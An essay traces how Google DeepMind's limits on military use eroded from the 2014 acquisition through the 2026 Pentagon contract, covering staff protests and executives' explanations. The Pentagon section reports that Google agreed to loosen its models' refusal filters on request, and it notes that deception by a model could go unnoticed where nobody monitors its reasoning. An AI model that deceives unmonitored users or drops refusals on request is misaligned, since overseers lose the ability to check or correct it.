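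A DeepMind spokesperson told The Verge that the lab still had "operational autonomy". This was probably true, as Tim Smith wrote in the technology site Sifted, during the boom that followed ChatGPT, that DeepMind had worked largely independently "until recently". That autonomy let DeepMind choose its research and hire its own people, but it did not let DeepMind decide who used the results.

### The merger and the end of the military ban

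DeepMind lost much of its remaining independence in April 2023, when Google merged it with Google Brain. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to avoid falling behind in AI. Hassabis then ran a larger unit that included researchers he had never managed.

The merger also made it harder to say what counted as DeepMind's technology under the military ban, because after April 2023 people from both laboratories were building the same models, including the Gemini family. If the ban still applied to the work of DeepMind's people and to their methods, it would have covered most of Google's best AI, a far larger restriction than Google had accepted in 2014. If it applied only to what the old laboratory had made, it would have mattered less with every new model.

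Google acted as though the ban no longer restricted it. TIME reported that by August 2024 Google had bundled DeepMind technology into its cloud software and was selling it to governments and militaries, including Israel's Ministry of Defense. In April 2024, an employee told the magazine that DeepMind might once have been unhappy about military work, but "this isn't really our decision any more".

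When and how the ban stopped applying is not public. In May 2018, The New York Times described it as a term of the sale, and by 2024 Google was selling the technology to militaries. Alphabet may have formally cancelled the term between those dates, perhaps when the talks ended in 2021 or at the merger in 2023. It may also never have cancelled it. Google's lawyers could have understood the ban as a promise that DeepMind would take on no military projects, which would not prevent an army from buying an ordinary cloud service that contained DeepMind's methods. That reading would be hard to reconcile with Hassabis's description, in which the technology was not to be *used* for military purposes at all.

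*Why I left Google DeepMind* reproduces a 2025 exchange between Hassabis and TIME. The interviewer recalled the 2014 contract, said that DeepMind had since restructured and that militaries were now buying its technology, and asked Hassabis whether he had compromised. He said he had not. He didn't dispute the interviewer's account, but he didn't say who had released Google from the promise, or when.

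DeepMind's public rules changed over the same period. In *How our principles helped define AlphaFold's release*, Kavukcuoglu, Kohli and colleagues (2022) described how the laboratory's own Operating Principles had guided the release of its program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Two months after the merger, The Next Web (2023) reported that those principles still specified what the laboratory refused to pursue, and that a committee of researchers, ethicists, engineers and policy staff met regularly to discuss projects. By September 2024 Alexandra Belias, Google DeepMind's head of product policy, was describing a different basis for its reviews. In her slides, *Navigating the Ethical Use and Governance of AI* (2024), she wrote that "our AI Principles" guided the unit and that a Responsibility and Safety Council evaluated its research, projects and collaborations.

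Slides for an outside audience may have left out the older document. But the internal reviewers Belias described applied Google's rules, and they could not have kept a rule that Google decided to drop.

### Project Nimbus and the letter of 2024

Of Google's military sales, those under Project Nimbus caused the most trouble inside the company. Kerr (2024), in *Google worker says the company is 'silencing our voices'*, valued the project at $1.2 billion. Google presented Nimbus as ordinary government business. A spokesperson told TIME that Israeli ministries were using Google's commercial cloud, and that the work was not aimed at sensitive, classified or military tasks "relevant to weapons or intelligence services". Pichai said that Israel's Ministry of Finance had issued the request for bids. The Californian broadcaster KQED reported his remark alongside the Israeli government's own description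 of the project, which names the Ministry of Defense and the Israel Defense Forces as partners.

Other documents point to military customers. In April 2024 TIME published details of a contract for Google to advise the Ministry of Defense on its "landing zone", the ministry's own entry point to Google Cloud. The ministry wanted automated tools there for several of its units, and Google's consultants were to spend a year on the work. The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reported that the armed forces were Nimbus customers too. None of this establishes that DeepMind's technology helped anyone choose a target. But as Hassabis described the 2014 condition, it ruled out use in a defence ministry's logistics software as well as in a targeting system.

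Google fired dozens of workers in April 2024 after protests against Nimbus. On 16 May, staff at Google DeepMind sent their leaders a letter, which TIME reported in August. Nearly 200 people, about 5 per cent of the unit, had signed it. They wrote that any involvement with the military or with weapons manufacturing damaged the laboratory's standing in responsible AI and went against its mission and the AI Principles. They added that the letter was not about the politics of any particular conflict.

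The signatories wanted Google DeepMind's leaders to do three things:

- investigate reports that militaries and weapons manufacturers were using Google Cloud;
- cut off military users' access to DeepMind technology;
- create a governance body responsible for keeping military customers away from the technology in future.

The staff's last two demands, for a new body and an end to military access, amounted to asking for the protections of 2014. They would have had little reason to make these demands if the ethics board had been doing its job and the ban had been in force. In the passages TIME quotes, they appealed to Google's principles rather than the terms of the sale. They may not have known the terms well, or they may have thought that only the principles still mattered.

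Lila Ibrahim, the unit's chief operating officer, answered at a staff meeting in June. According to notes TIME reviewed, she said DeepMind would not design or deploy AI applications for weapons or mass surveillance. She also said Google Cloud's customers were legally bound by its terms of service and acceptable use policy, which forbids using its products for violence that could cause death or injury.

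Ibrahim's first assurance was close to Google's own pledge, and it did not address the signatories' complaint. They objected to armies having access to what the laboratory had already built, not to colleagues designing weapons. Her second assurance addressed customers, but it soon looked doubtful. In December, The Intercept's *Documents Contradict Google's Claims About Its Project Nimbus Contract With Israel* (2024) reported that Google's general terms of service did not cover the Nimbus deal. Ibrahim may well have believed what she told staff six months earlier, since a laboratory executive might not have seen a cloud contract. If so, she was vouching for a safeguard she could not check. Google may have had trouble checking it as well, because several employees told TIME that the company had limited insight into how government customers used its systems.

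Three months after the letter, Google had met none of the demands, according to four people who spoke to TIME. One called the company's statement on Nimbus "so specifically unspecific that we are all none the wiser". The 2018 petitioners, who made up about the same share of Google's workforce as the letter's signatories did of DeepMind's, had won a public promise in about two months. The comparison is rough, because the petitioners were about twenty times as numerous and newspapers had their petition early on, whereas the DeepMind letter stayed private all summer. The firings in April had also given staff a reason to be careful. Even so, the DeepMind signatories got very little from their managers, although AI researchers were scarce and their grievance was specific.

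### Lapsed, or exchanged for influence

The table below shows roughly where the safeguards stood at the end of 2024. It includes the statement on autonomous weapons that the Future of Life Institute organised in 2018, because DeepMind itself signed it, as well as its founders.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it | Who could change it | Position at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics board | Its members, reportedly including the founders | Not public | Reportedly met once; AI Principles used instead |
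| Military ban | Not public | Not public | Not observed |
| Independence | Nobody outside Alphabet | Google | Largely gone after the merger |
| Statement on autonomous weapons | Nobody, beyond public criticism | The signatories, by breaking their word | Still public |
| Google's AI Principles, as applied to DeepMind | Google's reviewers and executives | Google | In force, including the weapons item |

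Two of DeepMind's safeguards, the board and the military ban, had lapsed in practice before Google changed the 2018 pledge, although either could still exist in a contract that nobody invokes. The pledge had therefore become more important to DeepMind. In 2018 it added little protection, because the military ban was already broader. By 2024 it was the only public rule, apart from the narrower statement on autonomous weapons, that still kept DeepMind's work out of weapons, and Google could withdraw it without DeepMind's agreement.

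The other reading is that DeepMind's leaders gave up formal protection and gained influence in its place. Hassabis later argued that real trust and a role in decisions were worth more than formal guarantees, and his own experience offers some support for this. The ethics board was backed by a contract but reportedly met only once. Enforcing the military ban would have meant confronting the company that paid for the research. The ban also covered only DeepMind's work, whereas an executive whom Pichai trusts can argue about all of Google's AI, including matters that nobody thought to put in a contract in 2013.

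He came to this view after years of asking for the guarantees and being refused. He may have learned from the experience or been making the best of a defeat. Trust and guarantees are also compatible, since a founder with a say in the company's decisions could use it more boldly if a contract protected the laboratory when he lost the argument.

If influence had replaced the military ban, DeepMind's leaders would probably have stopped or narrowed some military sale before 2025, but no public source describes them doing so. They may have won concessions in private, and a deal that Google declined might never have become public. But military sales continued after the staff letter, in which the signatories asked the leaders to use this kind of influence and said they believed the leaders shared their concerns.

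Hassabis's position may have been weakening too. Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, quotes a Google DeepMind engineer as saying that the company had been moving reporting lines away from Hassabis for some time before he stepped down as chief executive. A Google spokesperson denied that power was shifting to California and said the unit would keep its research autonomy.

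Hassabis may also have stopped wanting what he asked for in 2014. In 2025 he told TIME that the world had become more dangerous and that AI companies needed to work with governments. If he already thought so in 2024, the sales to militaries do not show that Pichai was ignoring him. They would mean that the laboratory's protection now depended on its founder's opinion, and that staff who had joined because of the old promise could not hold him to it.

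## The 2025 removal and what it is said to show

On 4 February 2025, Google dropped its last broad public rule keeping its AI out of weapons. Hassabis and Manyika signed the blog post that announced the updated AI Principles. It opened with the company's sixth annual report on responsible AI and a new edition of its Frontier Safety Framework, a set of procedures for handling dangerous abilities in advanced models. About halfway through, they wrote that they were updating the Principles "to focus on three core tenets": bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. They did not mention that the update removed all four of the 2018 refusals.

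Journalists identified the removal by comparing the new page with old copies. Bloomberg's report, *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (Love, Solon and Alba, 2025), relied on screenshots of the missing section. *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) quotes TechCrunch's Maxwell Zeff, who credited Bloomberg with spotting the change first. The Washington Post's *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025) used an Internet Archive copy to show that the list was still up on 30 January, so Google took it down within the next five days. A Google spokesperson answered Bloomberg's request for comment with a link to the blog post and declined to answer the Post's specific questions about weapons and surveillance.

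Google's June 2018 post is still online with the four refusals intact, under a dated note saying that the company has "made updates" to the Principles. Anyone could compare the two versions, but someone who read only the note or the new post would not have known there was a reason to. Google probably expected the deletion to be unpopular.

### The old and new wording

| Subject | 2018 Principles | 2025 Principles |
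|---|---|---|
| Benefits and risks | Proceed where "overall likely benefits substantially exceed the foreseeable risks and downsides" | Develop and deploy where "likely overall benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks" |
| Overall harm | Refuse technologies likely to cause it; where there is a material risk, proceed only if benefits substantially outweigh risks | Use design, testing, monitoring and safeguards to "mitigate unintended or harmful outcomes" |
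| Weapons | Refuse weapons or other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury | No mention |
| Surveillance | Refuse it where it violates "internationally accepted norms" | No mention, beyond a general promise to promote privacy and security |
| International law and human rights | Refuse technologies whose purpose contravenes widely accepted principles | Use human oversight, due diligence and feedback to "align with" such principles |
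| Human control | "Appropriate human direction and control" | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| Military customers | Continue work in areas such as cybersecurity, training and search and rescue | No mention |

The change matters most for weapons. Suppose a democratic government under attack asks Google to write guidance software for a missile. The sale is lawful, and Google believes it would do more good than harm. On the stricter reading of the 2018 pledge, Google would have had to refuse. Under the new text, it may accept if it judges that the benefits substantially outweigh the risks. The loss is less clear for surveillance, because spying that breaks international human rights law would still conflict with the new Principles. The only surveillance newly permitted is monitoring that is lawful but violates an accepted norm.

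The commitment on human rights survived in a weaker form. In 2018 Google ruled out a class of technologies, but in 2025 it instead promised procedures meant to keep its AI consistent with what users want, social responsibility, and accepted standards of international law and human rights. Google did not rank these aims, so it is unclear what should happen when the user is an army whose goals conflict with the law. Hassabis and Manyika wrote more firmly in their post that Google's work would "stay consistent with" international law and human rights, but the Principles do not include that sentence.

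Google does not appear to have changed the text since. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' policies, captured the Principles on 24 September 2026 and checked them again on 21 October. It had recorded no change since it began tracking, and the passages it quotes on risks, oversight and testing match the 2025 wording exactly. In February 2026, *Our 2026 Responsible AI Progress Report* (Richardson and King, 2026) still presented the Principles as the basis for Google's products and research. King is Google DeepMind's vice president for responsibility.

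### Google's case for the change

Hassabis and Manyika argued first that AI had outgrown the 2018 rules. It had gone from "a niche research topic in the lab" to a technology that billions of people use and countless organisations build on. The G7 and the International Organization for Standardization had also published AI frameworks since 2018, and Google based its own progress report on one from NIST, the US government's standards institute.

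Their other argument was political. They described "a global competition taking place for AI leadership" and said that democracies should lead it, "guided by core values like freedom, equality, and respect for human rights". They concluded that companies and governments that shared those values should work together on AI that, among other things, "supports national security".

Hassabis went into more detail in Paris the following week, in an interview reported in Axios' *Google's Hassabis explains shift on military use of AI* (2025). He said that "Western democratic values are under threat" and that Google was "duty bound" to help where it was "uniquely suited and capable of helping". His examples were defences against cyberattacks and biological attacks that use AI. He also said that many suppliers, Chinese and Western, now offered capable models, and that much of the technology had become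 a commodity.

A good argument against a flat refusal is that the pledge, on its stricter reading, stopped Google from helping to shoot down missiles aimed at a city, which few of the 2018 protesters can have had in mind. Hassabis made a related point to his biographer, Sebastian Mallaby, in a passage that *Why I left Google DeepMind* reproduces. He said that people who write "bright-line principles years in advance" will probably draw the lines in the wrong places. He was talking about safety charters, but the reasoning applies readily to the weapons pledge too.

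Google could have changed what its weapons pledge prohibited instead of removing the pledge. Turner's 2026 proposal, for example, would have required human control over the use of force while exempting defences against incoming munitions. Even assuming, for the sake of argument, that democracies would lose to authoritarian states without military AI, Turner calls Google's conclusion a false dichotomy because the company could supply AI for some military uses and refuse others.

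Hassabis's examples also do little to explain the deletion, because Google could have done everything he described with the pledge in place. In 2018 Pichai had listed cybersecurity among the military work that Google would continue, and none of the four refusals barred research on biological defence. The weapons item blocked other work, such as targeting software, but Hassabis did not give that as a reason.

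The commodity argument has a similar problem. If an army can get a model nearly as good elsewhere, Google's refusal protects fewer people, but a democracy also loses less when Google refuses. Google had already considered this in 2018. In the seventh objective, it told reviewers to consider whether a technology was "unique or more generally available", and whether Google was supplying a general tool or a custom one. Hassabis and Manyika kept a version of the second test in their post. Google dropped the refusals that had accompanied these tests in 2018, leaving only the tests in 2025.

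The new Principles also do not distinguish between democratic governments and others, so a reader persuaded by Google's argument about democracies still has to trust the company to choose its customers accordingly.

Walker, by then the chief legal officer, gave employees a shorter explanation at a staff meeting that HR Grapevine (2025) reported on 13 February. He told them that "a lot has changed since 2018" and that it was "good for society that Google has a role in those conversations". Executives were facing more than 190 questions from staff, though the meeting also covered Google's diversity policies. Walker's answer does not explain why Google needed to drop the pledge, since the company had promised in 2018 to look actively for more work with the military and could have joined those conversations with the pledge in place. In Alphabet Workers Union's *Statement from AWU-CWA Regarding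 Google Abandoning Its AI Ethics* (2025), the union's president, Parul Koul, complained that Google had dropped the commitment "without input from its employees or the broader public".

Google may have had reasons that it did not give. The post appeared two weeks after Pichai attended Donald Trump's inauguration, and Trump had quickly rescinded a Joe Biden order requiring AI safety practices, as the AFP report in Fortune noted. Love and colleagues connected the deletion to a wider policy change at large technology companies, several of which were cutting their diversity programmes. OpenAI and Meta had relaxed their limits on military use during 2024. A company of Google's size probably started redrafting its principles before the inauguration, though not necessarily before the election, so the timing suggests a political motive but does not prove one.

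### Objections from rights groups

Human rights organisations responded within two days. In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), researcher Matt Mahmoudi warned that Google could now sell technology for mass surveillance, for software that generates targets, and for drones that carry out semi-automated "signature strikes", attacks on people whose behaviour fits a pattern. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, told Bloomberg that Google "will probably now work on deploying technology directly that can kill people".

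Google had not announced any weapon, and removing the pledge did not show that it planned to build one. But while the pledge was in place, employees and customers did not have to guess whether Google had such plans.

Several critics focused on the wording. *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), from the American privacy organisation EPIC, cited a WIRED report that the vague new language would leave room for military weapons and surveillance. The digital rights group EFF listed the four refusals and said they were all gone, which overstates the change a little, since some language on harm and international law survived. *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, complains more precisely that a clear commitment had given way to an "almost meaningless reference to human rights".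 Under the old pledge, a journalist with a contract in hand could have shown that Google had built a weapon, but it is hard to see what would break a promise of due diligence.

Human Rights Watch admitted in *Google Announces Willingness to Develop AI for Weapons* (2025) that nobody could be sure how closely Google had followed its old principles, but thought they had still been useful because workers could at least cite them when objecting to a project. The 2024 letter from Google DeepMind staff supports this. Its signatories cited the AI Principles when they asked for an end to military access. Nine months later, Google had removed the part that best supported their case.

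Human Rights Watch and Amnesty both concluded that governments should pass binding laws instead of relying on companies' promises. In a letter to Pichai dated 19 February, Senator Markey's office (2025) accused Google of "seemingly reversing a key promise". Hassabis and Manyika had pointed to Google's terms of use, which prohibit illegal uses of its services, as a remaining protection. But that prohibition does not cover lawful weapons, and The Intercept had reported two months earlier that Google's general terms did not govern its largest contract with Israel.

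### Hassabis's claim that nothing had changed

In Paris, Hassabis told Axios that "our values and our intent has not changed" and that "we're the same people who we were yesterday". This was at least consistent with the change he had just announced, since people can rewrite a document without changing their values, but he made a stronger claim in April.

In TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) asked Hassabis whether he had compromised on the 2014 terms for the chance to build AGI. Hassabis denied it, then talked mostly about the AI Principles, a different document with a different author. He said Google had "updated things recently", partly because nobody could still assume that democratic values would win. He added that working with governments would also help Google work with regulated industries such as banking and health care. "Nothing's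 changed about our principles," he said. The fundamental thing, according to him, had always been to weigh the benefits, which had to "substantially outweigh the risk of harm", and respect for international law and human rights was "all still in there".

Much of this is accurate. Both versions include a test of benefits against risks. Both also refer to international law and human rights, though the second does so less firmly.

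The weapons item, however, contained no such test. Hassabis's summary fairly describes the seven objectives of 2018 but omits the unconditional weapons pledge that followed them.

A sympathetic listener could take "principles" to mean Google's underlying values, though that reading fits poorly with what happened in 2018. On that reading, Google weighed weapons work in 2018 and ruled all of it out, then weighed it again in a more dangerous world and no longer did. The position is coherent, and Hassabis admitted in the same answer that Google had updated something. But Pichai had called the 2018 principles "concrete standards", and employees who had asked for a policy against warfare technology would probably not have accepted a promise to keep weighing it.

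Turner rejects the claim. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he contrasts it with Hassabis's announcement that the prohibitions had been removed, and writes that "both cannot be true". He raised the discrepancy in an internal discussion channel on his last day, and many colleagues said they were disappointed. He also denies that weighing benefits against harms is a principle. He argues that people commit to a principle in advance so that they cannot talk themselves out of it later, and that nobody can violate a rule of "I'll decide when I see it".

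That last step is too strong, because a company that knowingly sold something whose harms clearly exceeded its benefits would violate a weighing rule. But Turner is right about the practical difference. Google does the weighing itself, with information that outsiders lack, so they could rarely show that it had broken the rule. In February, Hassabis asked people to rely on Google's own weighing when he said that it had "the right committees" and the right people in senior positions to think through difficult trade-offs.

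### Three readings of Hassabis's part in it

Some people read the removal as proof that DeepMind's restrictions never bound Google. On this account, Hassabis had no binding restriction to give up in 2025. Google alone had written the pledge and could withdraw it. It had signed the Maven contract while the acquisition conditions were in force, and by 2024 it was selling DeepMind's technology to armed forces. Hassabis and Manyika did not mention DeepMind's 2014 sale to Google in their post, which makes sense if nobody at Google still thought it was relevant.

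This reading may go too far in saying "never". Reports that Google was selling DeepMind's technology to militaries date from 2024, ten years after the acquisition, so the conditions may have worked for much of that time. They could have applied to DeepMind without binding the rest of Google. There is good evidence that DeepMind could not hold Google as a whole to any commitment, but much less evidence about what happened to DeepMind's own work before the merger.

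Another possibility is that Hassabis kept his influence but changed his mind. His statements support the change of mind. He gave much the same reasons in February and April 2025, and TechSpot reported in 2026 that he was comfortable with Google's position and thought it sensible to help democratically elected governments with cybersecurity and biosecurity. He told TIME that such work was "a moral duty", a stronger statement than loyalty to Google required. He told Mallaby that he had gone "from idealist to realist, but hopefully still with your values".

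The evidence that he kept his influence is weaker. In Paris he repeated that he did not think there should be lethal autonomous weapons, though he added that some countries were building them and "that's just a reality". The new Principles do not mention such weapons. If he had real power over the text, he could have asked for a sentence about them. Perhaps he didn't want one, given what he thought of bright lines, but then the limit is only his personal opinion.

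The remaining reading is that Google overruled Hassabis and he signed the blog post anyway. He had already lost the argument over DeepMind's independence. Perrigo observed that building AGI takes computing power that only a few technology giants possess, which "gives Google more leverage over Hassabis than he might like to admit". Hassabis has wanted to build AGI all his life, and he might well have signed an unwelcome post to keep his access to Google's computers. His signature would also have been valuable to Google, since he was the person best known for demanding the opposite.

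But no one has reported that Hassabis objected. Manyika could have signed the announcement alone, and Hassabis could have said far less afterwards. Instead, he has defended the decision with a conviction that would be unusual if Google had overruled him. He also had some power within Google, because he had shared a Nobel Prize the previous autumn and the company badly needed its AI unit to catch up with its rivals.

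These readings overlap more than their supporters tend to admit, because they conflate whether Hassabis could have stopped the change with whether he wanted to. Google may not have been bound by anything DeepMind had negotiated, and Hassabis may also have agreed with the removal. A person who has lost the same argument for years can come to believe the other side was right, and then no longer needs to be overruled. The record best supports a sincere change of view, whatever its cause, but it offers very little evidence of what would have happened if he had refused to sign.

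The next large military contract, the April 2026 agreement on classified work, offered a better test of the readings because they imply different terms. Fortune reported that the agreement allowed "any lawful purpose".

| Reading | Terms one would expect | What one would expect of Hassabis |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's restrictions never bound Google | Whatever the law allows and competitors accept | His opinion makes no difference to the terms |
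| He kept his influence but changed his view | Broad military use, with binding limits on autonomous weapons; custom work mainly on cyber defence and biosecurity | He defends the contract and can point to limits he obtained |
| Google overruled him | Few or no binding limits, even on autonomous weapons | He says little in public, and any objections emerge later from colleagues or after he leaves |

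Binding limits on autonomous weapons would be some evidence of Hassabis's influence, though Google might also agree to them to calm its staff. Their absence would count heavily against the idea that he had kept his influence, unless he had also stopped opposing those weapons. It would not help decide between the other two readings, since weak terms would be expected under both. Deciding between those would require knowing what Hassabis privately asked Pichai for.

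## The 2026 Pentagon contract as a second test

Google signed its agreement on classified work at 4 p.m. on 27 April 2026, according to Bloomberg, by amending a contract from July 2025. The Pentagon had hired Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI that month to build prototype AI tools for the armed forces, for up to $200 million each. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of documents from those deals, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit. By September the government had released OpenAI's contract for classified networks but not Google's. Public knowledge of Google's terms comes from The Information, which relied on one person familiar with the matter, and from other reporters' sources.

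### What Google agreed to

The contract lets the Pentagon use Google's models for "any lawful government purpose". Transformer's *Google’s Pentagon deal blindsided its own AI researchers* quotes another sentence from the contract, which covers the uses that worried staff most. In it, the parties agree that Google's AI is not meant for, and "should not be used for", either "domestic mass surveillance" or autonomous weapons, including the selection of targets, "without appropriate human oversight and control".

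Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, objected that "should not" is weaker than "shall not" or "will not". In a contract, "shall not" creates a duty that a court can enforce, while "should not" expresses a preference. On Bullock's reading, which The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* reports, the Pentagon would not breach the contract by using Google's AI in the ways the sentence discourages.

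Even as advice, the sentence is limited. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, pointed out that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person is involved between identifying a target and firing. The phrase may also apply to surveillance, in which case the parties did not discourage mass surveillance with such oversight. The word "domestic" also leaves out people in other countries.

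Google also accepted that it has no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. It promised to help adjust the safety settings and filters that make its models refuse certain requests if the government asks. For example, if Gemini refused an officer's request to pick targets for a drone that will fire without further approval, officials could ask Google to change the settings, provided the use was lawful. Google could reply that both sides agreed the system should not do this, but it would probably still have to help.

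Bullock told Beatrice Nolan that Google would have to remove such safeguards. OpenAI says it kept "full discretion" over its own, according to Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, thought Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

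The main binding limit is therefore the law. Legal experts told Nolan that American agencies can legally buy people's data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which in practice amounts to mass surveillance. The Decoder noted that the Pentagon has not ruled out fully autonomous weapons.

Google would also have trouble noticing misuse. The Next Web's *Google signed the Pentagon’s classified AI deal* explained that classified networks are cut off from the public internet, so the company cannot see what officers ask its models or what they do with the answers. Google stresses that it supplies only API access, in which the customer's software sends requests to a standard commercial model. Turner finds the phrase misleading because people imagine those requests going to Google's servers, where the company could check them. He guesses that Google installs servers inside the military's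 own data centres. He also warns that deception by a model could go unnoticed, whatever the Pentagon's intentions. Developers look for signs of deception in the reasoning a model writes before answering, and a classified site may have nobody trained to do so.

The immediate risk may be smaller than this suggests. A Google DeepMind researcher who opposed the deal told Nolan that models like Gemini are too slow and large to run on a drone. The researcher worried more about the precedent, because later, more capable systems might go to the military on the same terms.

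The agreement plainly breaks the 2014 acquisition condition as Hassabis described it, because the Pentagon is a military customer and DeepMind's people helped build Gemini. A conflict with the 2018 pledge would have been harder to prove, since Google was supplying a general-purpose model instead of designing a weapon. But Google would still have had to explain how it could offer a model for every lawful use while refusing to deploy AI for weapons. The 2025 Principles only require Google to judge that the benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner asks how Google can judge this without knowing what the uses will be.

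### Petitions, a union and resignations

Staff began organising two months before the signing. In late February the Pentagon was threatening to restrict the use of Anthropic's products in defence work, by designating the company a supply chain risk, unless it dropped its limits on military use. Turner wrote a petition asking Dean to "do everything in your power" to stop Google from making a deal that crossed the same red lines. By his count, about 250 people in Google DeepMind and Google's research division signed within a day or two, though Transformer puts the number at over 100. Many of them opposed warrantless surveillance of anyone in the world, but they left foreigners out of the request to improve its chances, which Turner now regrets.

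Dean did more in public than any other Google executive. He posted that mass surveillance violates the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches. In March he signed an amicus brief (a court submission from outsiders to a case) supporting Anthropic. Google did not file one, although Microsoft did.

More than 600 employees (560 or 580 in earlier press counts) then signed a letter urging Pichai to refuse all classified work. They argued that if Google accepted such work, it could not be sure of avoiding harmful uses because it would not know about them. According to Quartz (2026), they also wanted full disclosure of current Pentagon contracts and a standing ethics board that included employees. The signatories included more than 20 directors and vice presidents, The Next Web reported, and about a third stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation. Bloomberg's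 *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) made the letter public on 27 April, and Google signed the agreement the same day.

Google did not tell its staff about the deal. According to Transformer, they shared news stories in group chats, and the closest thing to an announcement was a note in that Monday's internal newsletter, in which Walker wrote that Google supported the "consensus" on lawful use of AI but did not mention a deal. One researcher told Nolan that the letter later reached about a thousand signatures, but that some colleagues had never heard of it.

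Staff in London then sought to unionise. In *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*, Nolan (2026) reported on 5 May that 98 per cent had voted in favour. Only Google DeepMind employees who already belonged to the Communication Workers Union took part, so the figure provides little evidence of support in the rest of the office. The organisers wanted Google to end military use of its AI by the United States and Israel, restore the 2018 pledge, create an independent ethics body, and let individuals refuse work on moral grounds.

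On 20 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but offered mediated talks, according to Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). On 12 November the Communication Workers Union and Unite asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that settles disputes over union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) quotes a union officer's complaint that management had treated the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", and Google's reply that it had acted in good faith throughout.

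The ballot had still not taken place on 1 December, when Steinhorn (2026), in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage*, put the number of staff it would cover at 1,200. Even a clear win might not affect the Pentagon agreement. Employees told Steinhorn that the company takes the legal position that a union may bargain over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts people work on.

A few people left Google. In June, *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had resigned, whom Turner identifies as René Mayrhofer, head of security for the Android platform. Turner resigned the same month. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist who had called the contract's safeguards "meaningless weasel words" in April, left in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a BBC report, reports that Kirsch thought Google's oversight was too weak for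 it to deploy AI safely in classified settings.

Liguori also resigned in October. She had joined in 2023 to work on routing power through electrical grids. She told Biddle that she stopped working the day after the April deal became public, using sick leave and holiday. In her farewell letter she wrote that she no longer believed the technology would have "a net positive impact on society". So she objected to the race to deploy general-purpose AI as well as to the contract.

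### Turner's proposal

Turner gives the only detailed account of an attempt to change the terms from inside. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he warns that readers cannot verify his summaries of private conversations.

Turner assumed that Pichai would not care if a hundred research engineers quit, but might care about losing a few people who were hard to replace. He hoped Dean would tell Pichai that he could not stay if Google signed a bad deal. He wanted Dean to have something specific to ask for, so he took holiday to write a 25-page framework with contract language and an oversight system.

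The framework has two main rules. Google would not allow its AI in systems that select and attack targets without appropriate human control over each engagement, except for defences against incoming munitions. It also would not allow its AI to turn bulk data into intelligence on people who were not already under investigation. If a government insisted on "all lawful use", Google would ask for the legal memoranda behind the intended uses and decline those that broke its rules. A review body of seven senior staff, two of them from Google Cloud, would advise on contracts and could delay a deal by at most ten days. Google could overrule the body, but would have to disclose that to its AI staff in a yearly report.

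Turner had lunch with Dean on 17 March and proposed that he lead the review body, but Dean did not take up the idea. On 1 April Turner wrote directly to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the framework. They did not answer. After a reminder, one of them referred him to team members, who liked the framework but said he would not hear back for months. He then told the senior staff that a Pentagon memo gave contractors until early July to accept "any lawful use". He was still waiting for a decision when Google signed.

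Turner does not name the two policy officials, so we don't have their side, and he grants that they may have had a legitimate difficulty he didn't know about. Most chief executives would also refer an unsolicited 25-page document to specialists. Still, the episode suggests that Hassabis was not looking hard for a way to bind the Pentagon, because he had a draft proposal for doing so for almost four weeks and, on Turner's account, nobody finished evaluating it. But somebody at Google did want limits. Semafor's *Google staff protest AI-Pentagon deal* (2026), citing The Information, reported that Google's proposed deal included conditions on surveillance and autonomous weapons. It is not publicly known whether those conditions were firmer than the ones Google finally accepted, or who had asked for them.

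Turner also writes that senior managers had assured him Google would never sign an "all lawful use" deal. Transformer attributes a similar account to one DeepMind researcher, who could be Turner, so the two accounts may not be independent.

### Google's defence

Walker defended the contract in a memo the day after the signing. "We have proudly worked with defence departments since Google's earliest days," he wrote, according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. He argued that working with governments helps democracies benefit from responsible technology, and that Google had done classified work before, on cybersecurity, diplomatic translation and veterans' healthcare. In any case, governments could already run open-source AI on their own systems for national security. He agreed that AI was not appropriate for domestic mass surveillance, or for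 autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, and said Google would support military uses "in line with the approaches of other major AI labs".

The examples of earlier work do not explain why Google had to accept every lawful use, because Pichai had listed cybersecurity and veterans' healthcare in 2018 among the work Google would continue under the pledge. The point about open-source software is stronger, but the objection to Hassabis's 2025 commodity argument applies here too. If the Pentagon had other models to use, it could have managed without Google's.

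A spokesperson gave another reason, telling Bloomberg that providing access to commercial models stops short of developing special ones for the Pentagon. Google's engineers do work less closely on a weapon under that arrangement. The difference matters less to someone who is attacked, because a general model can also help choose a target.

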